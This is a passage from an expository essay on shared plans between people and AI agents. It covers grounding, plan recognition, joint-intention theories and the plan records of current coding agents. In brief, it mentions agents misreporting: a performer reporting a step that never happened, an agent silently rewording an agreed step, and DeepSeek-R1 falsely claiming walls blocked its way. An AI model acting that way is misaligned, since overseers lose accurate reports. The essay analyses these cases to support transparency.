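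In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan describes Don, who has emailed Michael about meeting at a restaurant. If Don gets no reply, he may telephone, depending on how much time he has. Besides sending the message, he needs evidence that Michael received it and understood it as Don meant it.

Silence is weak evidence of agreement because it has many possible causes. Michael may agree and see no need to say so. He may not have read the message, or he may be waiting for Don to name a time. Similarly, suppose the agent proposes to the laboratory manager on Wednesday afternoon that it treat rows with the same instrument and hour as duplicates, and has heard nothing by Thursday morning. She may have approved of the rule, or she may have been in meetings. The two could agree in advance that no answer within a day means yes. This would make her silence more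 informative, but only if she had seen the message.

What someone does next is often better evidence than silence. Traum and Heeman (1996) point out that when a new speaker builds on the previous remark, this suggests the remark was adequate. If the new speaker ignores it, something may have been wrong with it. The manager might answer the agent's plan by asking, "Can I have the list of removals by noon?" She hasn't said yes, but she probably wouldn't ask unless she meant to check the list.

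Grounding shows understanding, which is not the same as agreement. Someone who says "I see what you mean" may then say "but I'd rather not." People can also agree without understanding each other, as when the manager and the agent both accept "remove duplicate bookings" with different rules in mind. To find out which rule she means, the agent could show her three doubtful pairs, including "Chen" and "Chen, L.", and ask which are duplicates. This takes a minute of her time, which is worthwhile before a deletion but not before copying the sheet, because the agent can delete a bad copy.

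Even an explicit answer can leave it unclear whether the user is agreeing to a step or reporting that it is done. In the 1998 version of the air travel session, the user clicks "Ok" both to accept proposals and to signal that part of the job is finished. In a version that Rich and colleagues published the following year, "Your turn" replaces the second kind of "Ok." A plan record avoids this confusion if it has one button for "I agree to this step" and another for "I have done this step."

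### Reports and observations

A system can learn that a step is done from the performer's report or by observing the step itself. The 1998 version of Collagen treated the two as equivalent. Rich and colleagues justified this by assuming a close collaboration, in which both parties know and intend that each can see everything the other does. They noted that the design could also handle actions that one party can only report, such as an agent's work on a distant network.

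Their later video-recorder agent shows why the difference can matter. It tells the user to press Play on a camcorder and adds that a picture should appear on the television. The user says "Ok." The agent, which can check the signal, replies that it doesn't see a picture and suggests looking at the plug, the batteries and the power switch. The user says "Ok" again, and this time the agent confirms that the camcorder is working.

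The first "Ok" may have been honest, since the user may well have pressed Play. But the user was reporting an action, and the agent was looking for a result. A plan record should therefore specify whether "done" means that the action was taken or that the result was achieved. For the database load, the manager needs to know that every booking in the cleaned copy is in the database, not just that the command has finished.

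In another of the published samples, for a home thermostat, the user selects the bathroom and asks for 18 degrees, and the agent sets the temperature in the bedroom. This is probably a mistake in the article. But an agent that really did this could truthfully report that it had set a temperature, and somebody would have to check the thermostat to find out which room it had chosen.

Observation can't always confirm that a step was done. The agent can see that the manager kept the list of removals open for ten minutes, but it can't see whether she compared the names, so it depends on her report. She can check the load without relying on the agent's report by searching the database for a few bookings. It helps if the record includes the evidence along with the word "done," for example "manager reports check complete" or "comparison found no missing bookings." Readers can then tell which entries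 are based only on someone's report, which is useful because a performer can report a step that never happened.

### Inferring the goal from the action

If a user has to announce every goal before acting on it, keeping the record up to date becomes tedious. In early versions of Collagen, an email user had to say "Let's read a message" before selecting one, and "Let's read message in its own window" before opening it. Rich and colleagues first thought it reasonable to expect users to communicate enough for the agent to follow them, but they later called this onerous and added plan recognition, which infers a user's intentions from their actions.

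People constantly infer each other's plans from their actions. *Using Plan Recognition in Human-Computer Collaboration*, by Lesh, Rich and Sidner (1998), gives the example of two people locked out of their car. If one picks up a brick, the other can work out the proposed plan without being told.

When the user acts, Collagen looks for the smallest additions to the plan tree that would explain the action. It begins with the current goal and the unfinished steps below it, and tries recipes for those steps until one leads to the action. If it finds exactly one explanation, it adds that explanation to the tree. For example, if the manager opened the list of removals, an agent of this kind could mark her check as started without being told.

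If an action has several possible explanations, the agent can wait for another action that might show which is right, or it can ask. In the email example, the user reads a message from Chuck and then starts writing to Dan. This could be a reaction to Chuck's message or a new piece of business, so the agent asks which it is. The answer is useful later, when the user wants to know whether he ever reacted to Chuck. If nothing below the current goal explains an action, Collagen searches the rest of the plan. If that fails too, it records the start of a new goal that it can't identify.

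The search could easily become too large. Lesh and colleagues calculate that explaining one action takes at most about F × (R × S)^L attempts, where F is the number of unfinished steps at the ends of the tree's branches, R is the number of recipes for each step, S is the number of steps in a recipe, and L is the number of recipes the program may have to chain together. With four unfinished steps, two recipes for each, three steps in a recipe and chains of two recipes, the limit is 4 × 6², or 144. For several unexplained actions, this limit is raised to the power of the number of actions, so two actions give about 20,000 possibilities and three give about 3 million. This is a reason to ask before many unexplained actions accumulate.

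Lesh and colleagues tested plan recognition with a simulated email user in 100 randomised trials. The agent had 31 recipes, and plans averaged 5.2 actions. The user had to announce 4.4 goals per plan without plan recognition, but announced none and answered 1.2 questions per plan with it.

These figures are for an agent that asked once it had two unexplained actions. An agent that asked after one needed 2.6 questions per plan but always knew what the user was doing. An agent that waited for three needed 0.83 questions but was unsure of the user's purpose for an average of 2.14 steps. Average computing time rose from 0.68 seconds when the agent asked after one action to 1.32 seconds when it waited for three, so the worst case calculated above did not arise.

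The experiment shows that plan recognition can save a lot of communication when the recipes fit the task. It doesn't show how real people would feel about the questions, and a question that interrupts someone's work may disrupt them more than an announcement made in passing. Lesh and colleagues called their results preliminary and warned that they depended heavily on the task and the recipes. Collagen also had difficulty at first with actions that were nearly right, such as a correct action in the wrong order or with the wrong details. In 2000, its developers were extending it to recognise these actions so that the agent would not mistake them for something unrelated.

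### Inference with language models

Collagen can only recognise plans that its designers have described in recipes. A large language model has no such recipes, but it has learned about people's goals, and how they pursue them, from a great deal of text. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tested whether models can use this knowledge to infer what a partner intends when an instruction leaves something out.

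The test takes place on a grid with walls, coloured doors, keys and gems. A simulated person, the principal, walks towards a gem and asks the agent for help. In one example, the principal stops at a red door and says, "Can you get the red key?" The gem is behind both the red door and a yellow one. An agent that takes the request literally brings only the red key, while a more helpful agent also brings the yellow key.

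The instruction was clear in eight of the 20 scenarios, incomplete in six and ambiguous in six. Saad and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma-3-27B, which newer models have since surpassed. They gave each model two kinds of prompt. The basic prompt explained the game and gave two worked problems. The other gave seven worked examples with step-by-step reasoning and some extra rules, including one to infer which gem the person wanted. The researchers also gave 52 students ten scenarios each, with essentially the same information as the basic prompt.

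| Agent | Identified the goal, basic prompt | Identified the goal, seven examples | Gave the best plan, basic prompt | Gave the best plan, seven examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| Students | 80% | not tested | 71% | not tested |

Saad and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as the students when given the seven examples. The comparison favours the models, though, because the students did not get the longer prompt. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o was significantly worse than the students at identifying the goal. The sample is also small. GPT-4o's 85% is 17 out of 20 scenarios, so the lack of a significant difference from the students can't rule out a fairly large one.

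One scenario had two red keys, one within reach and the other behind a locked blue door. The principal asked for "the red key" while walking towards a blue one. Only 56% of the students' answers identified the right goal, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both did with the longer prompt. In another scenario, the gem was behind two red doors, and DeepSeek-R1 fetched one key and wrongly claimed that walls blocked the way to the other.

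Agents in this test had to commit to a plan in a single response. In the laboratory, an agent that misjudged the manager's goal in three cases out of 20 would need to tell her what it had inferred and give her a chance to object. An inference about what she wants is a good reason to propose a step, but it doesn't show that she has accepted the step.

### When the parties' copies differ

A plan recogniser can also make the two parties' understandings of the plan diverge, because the agent may add a step to its own tree without the user noticing. Rich and Sidner point out that the same thing happens when an agent plans ahead. If it adds a step for the user, the user may not intend to do it or even know it exists. In Collagen, the step stays in the agent's private plan until the two have communicated about it or the agent has recognised the same intention in the user's actions. The system tracks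 this by attaching notes to the tree's entries about who believes and intends what.

People's copies of a plan diverge too. Rich and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which one person instructs another in repairing an air compressor. The instructor, unaware that the base plate is already off, says to remove it, and the other person answers, "Already did." A refusal can reveal a similar difference, since a user may reject a step the agent proposes because she believes its effect has already been achieved.

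An agent can look for such differences before they cause trouble if it estimates what its partner knows. Suppose the bookings agent finishes removing duplicates at three o'clock and marks the step "done," but the manager last opened the plan file at noon. She probably still thinks the step is under way. She has the next step, so the agent should message her. It doesn't need to message her about the copying, which finished in the morning and requires nothing from her, and she would soon start ignoring its messages if it reported every change.

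The partner may also be wrong about whether the plan will work. Saad and colleagues cite research by Shvo and colleagues on agents that identify conflicting beliefs about whether a plan is valid and correct the misunderstanding through speech or physical action. It is less clear how reliably language models can estimate a partner's beliefs. Saad and colleagues also cite a study by Verma and colleagues in which small changes to the context made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 perform significantly worse in human-robot interaction tasks. Both models are old, but the finding is a reason to test an agent on more than one wording of the same situation.

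In the laboratory, much of the estimating is avoidable. If both parties use one file that shows when each of them last opened it, the agent can tell which changes the manager can't have read there. It still can't tell whether she read the others, so it has to ask her before it deletes anything based on a rule she may have scrolled past without reading.

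## When may a party change or drop an agreed step?

On Wednesday, the agent is removing duplicates from its copy of the bookings sheet when it finds the last 300 rows are unreadable. The original sheet has the same damage, so the agent can't finish the step it agreed to. The manager doesn't know this and has kept Thursday afternoon free to check the removals. The agent could stop, skip the damaged rows, look for a backup or write to her. Theories of joint action differ on which of these it may do and which it must do.

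### Stopping, and the duty to tell

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, begin with two drivers in a convoy, where A leads until B knows how to get home. Suppose each driver merely intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up leading and is free to speed off. If B recognises a street and knows the rest of the way, he can pull over to enjoy the scenery.

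The convoy can also fail when neither of these things happens. B sees A make a turn, wrongly concludes that A is lost, and makes other plans. Or B has car trouble but keeps driving, because he fears that if he stops, A will think he knows the way. Levesque and colleagues raised this as an objection to Grosz and Sidner's first definition of a shared plan, among others.

Their own theory begins with a single agent. An agent with a persistent goal believes it has not yet achieved the goal, and keeps wanting to achieve it until it believes that the goal has been achieved, that the goal is impossible, or that the reason for pursuing it no longer holds.

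Replacing "believes" with "mutually believe" is not enough to extend this to two parties. In a case like the damaged file, only the agent knows that the step is impossible. It can't keep a goal it thinks is impossible, so the two no longer share the goal, although the extended definition requires them to keep it until both know. Ending the commitment as soon as mutual belief ends would be no better, because any doubt about the other party would then dissolve the agreement.

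Levesque and colleagues therefore require something weaker of each party in the meantime. For the manager M, the agent A, a goal p and a reason q, their joint persistent goal comes to this:

```
M and A mutually believe that p is not yet true,
and mutually believe that both want p to become true,
and UNTIL they mutually believe that p is true,
       or that p will never be true,
       or that q no longer holds,
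    they mutually believe that each has a WEAK GOAL that p.
```

A party with a weak goal p either still wants p, or thinks p is true or impossible and wants both parties to know. From this, Levesque and colleagues prove that when a party privately discovers that p is true or impossible, it replaces its commitment to p with a commitment to make p's status mutually believed. The proof assumes that the party won't change its mind and that communication is always possible.

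The booking agent may therefore stop cleaning without asking, but it must tell the manager, and that duty lasts until both of them know. Once she knows, she can give up her Thursday slot, because a joint intention doesn't commit anyone to their own part in isolation. If two people agree to lift a piano and one of them can't, the other doesn't have to lift their end.

If the agent only suspects that the manager has lost interest, it has to keep working. Levesque and colleagues think this is rational, even though it seems wasteful, because the manager is committed to telling the agent if its work becomes pointless. If both parties quit at the first doubt, the joint work would collapse. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) describe this as a bargain in which agents accept some overhead so that they can share work in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

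The 1990 definition of a weak goal leaves out the case where one party privately learns that the reason for the goal no longer holds. For example, the manager might hear that the university is buying a booking system, so nobody will need the database. Wilsker (1996), in *A Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration Theories*, objects that the definition would let her drop the goal without telling the other party. Read strictly, the definition seems instead to hold her to the goal until both parties know that the reason is gone. Neither result is sensible, and Wilsker notes that a later paper by Cohen and Levesque also requires a party to report that a goal has become irrelevant.

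The grounds for stopping do not include finding a better use of one's time. A rival theory by David Kinny and colleagues, which Wilsker also reviews, lets a member leave for a more attractive opportunity if it tells the others. Under that rule, the agent could drop the cleaning for a more urgent job by sending one message. This makes an agreement easier to enter but less useful for planning, because the manager could not count on the Thursday check even if nothing went wrong.

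### Falling back to a partial plan

Under the SharedPlans theory, the damaged file removes only part of the plan. An agent can't intend to do something it believes it can't do, so the booking agent loses its intention to clean the sheet. A full shared plan requires that intention, so the plan becomes partial. Grosz and Kraus expected plans to need this kind of revision, because agents can have false beliefs and the world can change while they work.

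The manager and the agent still intend that the bookings reach the database. They still need a way to complete the plan, so they now have to decide what to do about 300 rows. At first, only the agent knows there is a gap.

The agent has to work out that it should report the gap, because no clause in the definition of a shared plan requires it to. The manager may have a backup, but she won't look for one unless she knows about the damage. Telling her would help the move succeed, so under the axioms about helping, the agent has a potential intention to write to her.

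That reasoning can fail at any step. The agent may not realise that she could have a backup, or it may expect to rebuild the rows itself by Thursday and see no reason to tell her. Wilsker considers communication an unresolved issue in the theory and quotes Grosz and Kraus on parties who abandon a collaboration: "Some people communicate in such situations; others do not." That describes people accurately, but it is too loose a specification for an agent whose partner is relying on it.

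The longer reasoning does have an advantage, because the agent can also use it to decide what to put in the message. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes simulated helicopters that wait while a scout looks over a battle position. A joint persistent goal obliges the scout to report that the scouting is finished. The others also need the enemy's coordinates to choose good positions, and a scout that intends the others to succeed has a reason to include those coordinates. In the laboratory, "step 2 is impossible" would satisfy the duty to notify, but the manager would be better able to help if the message were "The last 300 rows are unreadable, do you have a backup?"

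### What one party cannot cancel alone

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that people who share an intention are jointly committed to intending something "as a body". In her view, each of them therefore has obligations to the others and a right to expect the others to meet theirs. No party can remove these obligations alone.

On this view, the agent may not change the agreement from "all genuine bookings" to "all readable bookings" on its own when it finds damaged rows it can't read. If it skips those rows and carries on without asking the manager, she has grounds for complaint, even if she would have said yes. Likewise, she can't call off the job on her own unless the two agreed at the start that she could. A manager and a software agent usually would agree to that, and it is better to write it down than to assume it.

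Gilbert also holds that a shared intention can exist when none of the participants personally intends to act on it. Suppose two colleagues agree to write a report, and each privately decides not to do it. By her account, they still share the intention, and each still has a claim on the other. Under the SharedPlans theory, they no longer have a shared plan. Under Levesque and colleagues' definition, they no longer have a joint persistent goal, since neither wants the report written.

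John Searle's we-intentions, discussed earlier as the main alternative to individual intentions, bear less directly on this question. In Searle's example, business school graduates believe that they will help humanity by pursuing their own selfish interests. They have a collective intention if they make a pact to help humanity this way, but not if each simply pursues those interests, even though their actions may be the same in both cases. Searle uses the example to argue about what a collective intention is, which doesn't settle when someone may abandon one.

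### Combining obligations with intentions

In *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, Grosz and Hunsberger try to derive Gilbert's constraints without adding a new kind of intention. They argue that group activity differs from individual activity mainly in how intentions change. A person planning dinner alone can move it from Martha's house to Larry's by changing her mind. If two people plan the dinner together and only one changes her mind, they end up at different houses.

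So they add a rule to the SharedPlans theory. Each member has an ordinary intention that the group do the task, and may update that intention only in accordance with a group decision. The rule applies to subgroups as well as individuals. When the group makes a decision, every member must update their intentions to match. If the group picks a recipe, everyone must intend that somebody do each of its steps. If the group gives a step to one member, everyone must adopt the intentions that a shared plan requires for that step.

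A group also needs a procedure for making decisions. Grosz and Hunsberger require the procedure to specify what members can submit and when, which combinations of submissions amount to a decision, and how everyone learns the result. The group could decide by vote or unanimous consent, or it could delegate decisions to one member. Such delegation could properly give the manager the power to cancel.

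The rule exempts a member's own intention to do its assigned step from group decisions, because that member is the only relevant decision maker. The booking agent can therefore switch from one matching program to another without asking. It is less free to give up the step, because the manager and the agent both still intend that the agent clean the sheet, and this intention is subject to the rule. The exemption seems to cover how a member does its step rather than whether anyone does it.

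Grosz and Hunsberger claim to account for two of Gilbert's three features, the obligations and the ban on cancelling alone. They call the third, a shared intention that nobody personally intends to carry out, debatable and leave it out. This reconciliation works for most purposes, though a follower of Gilbert could object that the model assumes decisions create obligations without explaining why. The model is also of little help in the hours between a private discovery and the next group decision. On Wednesday afternoon the agent can't sincerely intend to clean the sheet, and it has no authority to change the plan. Levesque and colleagues designed their weak goal for that interval, so the two accounts work better together than alone.

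### What the record should show

Taken together, the theories call for an entry along these lines on Wednesday afternoon:

```
GOAL      All genuine bookings in the database, old sheet intact
          unchanged

STEP 2    Agent removes duplicates from the copy
          stopped by agent, Wednesday 14:10
          reason:    last 300 rows unreadable in copy and original
          manager:   sent 14:12, not yet acknowledged

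PROPOSED  Manager looks for a backup, agent restores the rows
          not agreed

STEP 3    Manager checks the removals, Thursday afternoon
          waiting for step 2
```

The record includes the line about the manager because the agent has a duty to notify her. A message she hasn't acknowledged doesn't fulfill that duty, so the agent should try again or reach her another way. Keeping the goal in the record shows that the parties have lost only one step, not the whole plan. The proposal has its own entry because the agent can suggest a change but can't make one alone. If the agent overwrote step 2 with "remove duplicates from readable rows", the manager might read the new wording on Thursday and think she had agreed to it.

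Work on a step ends when the step is achieved, impossible or no longer needed, but what the parties should do next depends on the reason. If the step is impossible, they need a new recipe, or a new performer if somebody else could manage it. If the step is no longer needed, they should check whether the later steps are still needed.

### What happened when people programmed the rules

GRATE\*, Jennings's system for managing electricity transport, was probably one of the first programs to apply a general theory of teamwork to a complex job. According to Tambe, it had a team of about three agents. One of them, the organizer, detected when joint action was needed, assembled the team and secured the members' commitments. Jennings separated commitment to the joint goal from commitment to the common recipe because agents should act differently depending on which one they drop. In the laboratory,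 the damaged file would end the commitment to the current recipe but leave the goal in place. Grosz and Kraus judged that the system showed the advantages of building explicit models of intention into agents that have incomplete information and face unpredictable events.

Tambe turned to a general theory after a simpler approach had failed. He and his colleagues built simulated helicopter pilots for military training exercises, and at first wrote a separate coordination plan for each situation they foresaw. This was adequate for two or three pilots. With larger teams, exercises in 1995 and 1996 produced one unforeseen breakdown after another:

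- A commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position.
- A scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report.
- A pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling anyone, so the company planned a needless detour around it.

Tambe's replacement, STEAM, consisted of 283 general rules based mainly on joint persistent goals. Each pilot, including the commander, keeps a copy of what the team mutually believes and can end a team task only by updating that copy, which normally means telling the others.

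STEAM also lets a pilot drop one role to take over another. If a task depends on a scout and the scout crashes, the remaining pilots look for a substitute. A pilot can volunteer unless its current role is also critical. It then announces the change to the team and gives up its old role. A member can therefore drop a step because the team needs that member more elsewhere, a reason that the definition of a joint persistent goal doesn't list.

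Reporting everything would have been too great a burden, so Tambe had the pilots weigh the harm of staying silent against the burden of sending a message. Let T be the chance that teammates don't already know a fact, M the harm from the resulting confusion, and C the burden of a message. Silence does T × M harm on average, so a pilot sends the message only if T × M is greater than C. Pilots flying in good visibility don't announce reaching a waypoint, because the others can see it and little depends on it, but they do announce enemy tanks, because a misunderstanding about those could be disastrous.

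The calculation changes if the pilot isn't sure the task is over. Let D be the chance that it is, and N the nuisance of a false alarm. The pilot then announces the end of the task only if D × T × M is greater than C + (1 − D) × N. Suppose the booking agent sees one odd character and thinks there is a 20% chance that the file is damaged. The manager almost certainly doesn't know (T = 0.9), an undetected fault would waste four hours, a message takes two minutes of her time, and wrongly cancelling her Thursday check would lose her an hour. In minutes, 0.2 × 0.9 × 240 is about 43, which is less than 2 + 0.8 × 60, or 50, so the agent shouldn't announce that the step has failed.

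In such cases, STEAM allows a milder message that reports only a threat to the task. Tambe gives this message a smaller benefit but no nuisance penalty, so "the file may be damaged, I'm checking" could well be worth sending. This is a useful addition to the original theory, which gives an agent no duty to report a mere suspicion. STEAM's pilots used only "low", "medium" and "high" rather than exact figures like these.

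To test the method, Tambe compared three versions of a four-pilot team under six conditions, which varied in factors including visibility and the cost of messages. "Balanced" pilots weighed costs as described, "cautious" pilots always communicated, and "reckless" pilots communicated only when the penalty for confusion was high. The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission under all six conditions, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages, or more. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position even under normal conditions.

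Constant communication made the cautious version too slow for larger teams. With all the pilots running on one workstation, it couldn't keep up with real time beyond six pilots in the attack mission and seven in a transport mission. Saying little can work well as long as everything goes to plan. The reckless team completed the transport mission with only one or two messages, but when Tambe made the transports arrive late at the meeting point, the others behaved inappropriately.

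The rules also partly carried over to new tasks. The transport team reused all 283, while a simulated football team used 110, partly because its players could not tell when a teammate had failed. Tambe reports that STEAM dealt with all nine breakdowns he had listed from the earlier exercises, though sometimes only in a limited way. If the only scout crashes and nobody can replace it, the company now flies home instead of waiting forever.

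The experiments are good evidence that selective reporting works better than constant reporting or near silence in these simulations. They are weaker evidence for the theory as a whole, because all three teams used STEAM, and Tambe compared it with the older hand-written plans mainly by reviewing the list of past failures. STEAM also does not address the hardest part of Gilbert's question, because pilots who disagree about what to do follow the leader, and Tambe left negotiation for later research.

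GRATE\* and STEAM were hand-built agents from the 1990s, and their designers wrote the duty to notify into the code. Their results don't show how reliably a language model would follow the instruction "tell the manager if you have to stop".

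## What do the plan records of today's AI agents contain?

Tambe's pilots each kept a copy of what the team mutually believed. Today's coding agents, which write and change software for a user, more often keep one list and show it to the user. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for messages between such agents and the user's editor, includes a type of message that reports the agent's plan. *Plan Operations*, a proposal by the contributor anna239 to extend that message, mentions implementations for the editor Zed and for two coding agents, Claude Agent and Codex.

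### A list the agent sends to the editor

In version 1 of the protocol, a plan is a list of entries. According to the Agent Client Protocol's *Agent Plan* page, each entry has three required fields:

- `content`, a readable description of what the task should accomplish;
- `priority`, which is high, medium or low;
- `status`, which is pending, in progress or completed.

The agent should report a plan when its language model makes one, and send updates as the work goes on. Every update must contain the complete list of plan entries, and the editor must replace the old list with the new one. The agent may add, remove or modify entries as it learns more about the task.

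Replacing the whole list is simple, and an editor that missed one update catches up with the next. But entries have no identifiers, so if "remove duplicates" becomes "remove duplicates from readable rows", the message doesn't show whether the agent reworded one step or dropped it and added another. An editor could compare the two lists and highlight the difference for the manager, but the rules for updating plans only require it to show the new list.

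The three statuses also can't distinguish all seven states the database load went through earlier. A load is "pending" whether the agent has only proposed it or the manager has already accepted it, assigned it and made it ready. There is no status for a load that failed halfway, so the agent has to leave it in progress or take it off the list.

As anna239 notes, the agent sends plans to the editor as one-way notifications, so the manager can object in the chat but can't correct the list and send it back as a plan.

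### What version 2 changes

Agent Client Protocol's *ACP v2 Draft* (2026) announced the first draft of version 2 on 20 July. The revision history in benbrandt's *Plan Variants* shows that the version 2 proposals moved from draft to a stage called Preview on 20 November. Developers can build on a Preview version, but its details may still change. The protocol's team completed the new plan operations, also on 20 November, as an optional addition to version 1 and a standard part of version 2.

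Each plan now has an identifier, so an agent can show several at once. Entries can have the status "cancelled", and developers can define their own statuses if the names begin with an underscore. The laboratory could add `_accepted` and `_failed`, though an editor that didn't support them might show only a generic label.

An agent can also send a plan as Markdown, a plain-text format with headings and lists, and can include the path of a file that holds it. An earlier revision had a separate plan type that contained only the file's location. The team dropped it in November because an editor without access to the agent's disk couldn't show the plan. The agent now always sends the text, which solves the earlier problem of a plan file in a folder that the manager never opens.

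The last addition is a message that removes a plan from the screen. Agents should send it when a plan is cancelled, for example because the user rejected it. A finished plan can stay, since it still shows what the agent did. Accepting a plan does not change how it looks.

In version 2, an agent should report that the whole session "requires action" if all its current work depends on an action by the user. The session's state would then reflect the manager's unfinished check, while the check's own entry could still read "pending".

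### Plan modes

An agent can send a list like this without anyone having agreed to it. A plan mode adds a point where the user has to answer.

Anthropic's *Permission modes* page describes plan mode in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In this mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, but does not edit the user's source code. Edits stay blocked until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. The user can open the plan in a text editor and change it before deciding whether to approve it.

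She can normally answer in three ways. She can approve the plan and let the agent continue in auto mode, in which a second model reviews its actions in her place. She can approve it and review each edit herself. Or she can keep planning and say what to change. The first two answers accept the same plan with very different amounts of supervision, so a record containing only the word "approved" would omit the kind of supervision she chose.

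The keyboard shortcut that normally switches modes approves the plan if the user presses it while the approval question is on the screen. Anthropic advises pressing Escape first to leave plan mode without approving. Someone who uses the shortcut out of habit may approve a plan without reading it, and the program can't distinguish this from deliberate approval.

One setting lets the user approve a plan and clear the planning conversation from the agent's input at the same time. Suppose the manager explained during planning that "Chen" and "Chen, L." are different people, but the plan lists only "remove duplicate bookings". If she uses this setting, the agent will start deleting bookings without her explanation. Users should first check that the plan includes everything important from the discussion.

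Similarly, the coding agent described in xAI's *Plan Mode* documentation explores the code and drafts a plan for approval before it edits anything. It can enter plan mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous. xAI recommends the mode for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and advises against it for obvious bug fixes and renaming.

### Task lists

Agents also keep lists to track their own progress. Anthropic has offered two sets of tools for this in Claude Code. The older tool, TodoWrite, rewrites the whole list with each update, as the Agent Client Protocol does. The newer Task tools give each item an identifier and can create or update items individually, so a program can follow a step even if the agent rewords it.

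Both sets of tools are on by default only for older models, up to Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Todo tracking* page, newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list. Anthropic suggests turning the tools on only if an application reads the list to log the agent's activity or display its progress. The default therefore seems to depend on whether the model needs the list rather than whether the user does, so users of better models may have less to read.

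Docker, a company that makes tools for running software, has a task list for agents that records order more explicitly than a numbered list can. Each task can have a list of other tasks it depends on, and it stays blocked until all of them are done. If the database load depends on the manager's check, the load is shown as blocked until someone marks the check as done.

However, when an agent deletes a task, the tool also removes that task from the dependency lists of all the others. An agent that deleted "manager checks the removals" would therefore unblock the load, and the remaining tasks would look in order.

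### Plans that the user can edit

In some research systems, the user and the agent write the plan together. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft prototype that can browse the web, run code and work with files. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, asks a question if the request is unclear, then drafts a plan. Each step has a title, a field for details and the name of the agent assigned to it.

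The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in a message or have the system generate another plan. Work begins only when she accepts the plan by pressing a button or typing "accept". If the Orchestrator later decides to replan, it returns to the planning stage and asks for her approval again.

Magentic-UI treats the user as a member of the team, so a plan can assign steps to her. The laboratory manager's check could be one of these steps, with some adjustment. The default instructions allow the Orchestrator to ask the user for clarification, but tell it to try the other agents first. That makes sense for a web form that an agent is struggling to fill in, but not for a check that a person has to do. The Orchestrator also decides in every round which agent to instruct next, so the name in an accepted step doesn't guarantee who will do the work.

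Mozannar and colleagues write that the plan users see "does not match the agent's internal representation", and that the system must be able to translate users' edits into the agent's plan. In the next sentence, they say that the user and the agent share the representation, a sequence of instructions in ordinary language. These statements seem contradictory, but the first may refer to the display and the second to the list of steps behind it.

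Besides the steps, the Orchestrator uses what Mozannar and colleagues call a progress ledger, which it generates in each round. The ledger contains the Orchestrator's judgement on whether the current step is complete, whether it needs a new plan, and what to tell which agent to do next. The user accepted the steps before the Orchestrator made any of these judgements. If the Orchestrator wrongly recorded the manager's check as complete, it would move on to the load while still following the plan as it understood it.

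The designers chose to write plans in ordinary language because users can read it. As a result, a plan has no formal way to include a branch, such as "if rows are unreadable, look for a backup". They could have avoided this limit by writing plans as Python programs, which can express far more than a fixed sequence of steps.

Users can also save a plan and attach it to a similar request later. In Grosz and Kraus's terms, a saved plan is only a recipe.

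Cocoa, a system that Feng and colleagues built for scientific research tasks, has a similar plan editor. Mozannar and colleagues report that either the user or the agent can carry out each step. They add that Cocoa's single agent can't hand work to the user on its own initiative or make a new plan after the planning phase.

### The bookings job as a record

At noon on Thursday, the agent has removed the duplicates and the manager hasn't yet looked at the removals. As a version 2 plan, the job looks like this:

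```json
{
  "sessionUpdate": "plan_update",
  "plan": {
    "type": "items",
    "planId": "bookings-move",
    "entries": [
      { "content": "Copy the bookings sheet",
        "priority": "high", "status": "completed" },
      { "content": "Remove duplicate bookings from the copy",
        "priority": "high", "status": "completed" },
      { "content": "Manager checks the removals",
        "priority": "high", "status": "pending" },
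      { "content": "Load the cleaned copy into the database",
        "priority": "high", "status": "pending" },
      { "content": "Notify the staff",
        "priority": "medium", "status": "pending" }
    ]
  }
}
```

The manager appears only in the wording of the third entry, so a program would have to interpret that sentence to find steps that are waiting for her. The rule against altering the original sheet is missing. The format requires a priority, which isn't in the SharedPlans definition and adds little here because the job needs all five steps.

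The table compares the record with what SharedPlans requires, and adds the steps of a Magentic-UI plan. "Empty" means the format has no field for the item, although someone could mention it in a description.

| SharedPlans requires | Agent Client Protocol record | Magentic-UI plan |
|---|---|---|
| A goal both parties intend | Empty | The user's request, kept alongside the steps |
| Steps | A description of each | A title and details for each |
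| Order | Position in the list | Position in the list |
| A performer for each step | Empty | The name of an agent, or the user |
| Acceptance by both parties | Empty | No field, but work waits until the user accepts |
| Constraints | Empty | Empty |
| A reason for each step | Empty | Empty |
| Commitment to the partner's success | Empty | Empty |

The table shows what someone, such as a colleague who takes over from the manager on Friday, could learn from the record alone. Where a cell is empty, the manager and the agent may still have settled the matter in conversation.

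That colleague would see the Agent Client Protocol record as a contractor's to-do list. The agent writes it, changes it and ticks off items, and the manager reads it. It doesn't state what the customer agreed to, as even a contract normally would. The Magentic-UI plan is closer to a shared plan because the user can write steps, take steps herself and refuse a new version. But a partner, unlike a contractor such as Tony, is committed to the other party's success, and the row for that commitment is empty for both systems.

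Writing down what the agent's commitment requires in this job would be more useful than just a field that said "committed: yes". The agent must keep the list of removals, in a format the manager can open, until she has finished with it, and must tell her if a step fails. She can check whether it has done these things.

A Markdown plan can hold them, along with the goal, the rule about the original sheet and the reasons for the steps. anna239 expects editors to show a high-level strategy next to a detailed checklist. The laboratory could similarly keep the terms of the agreement in one plan and the progress in the other. The agent could still replace either plan without asking, so the manager should keep her own copy of the terms.

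### A separate record of goals

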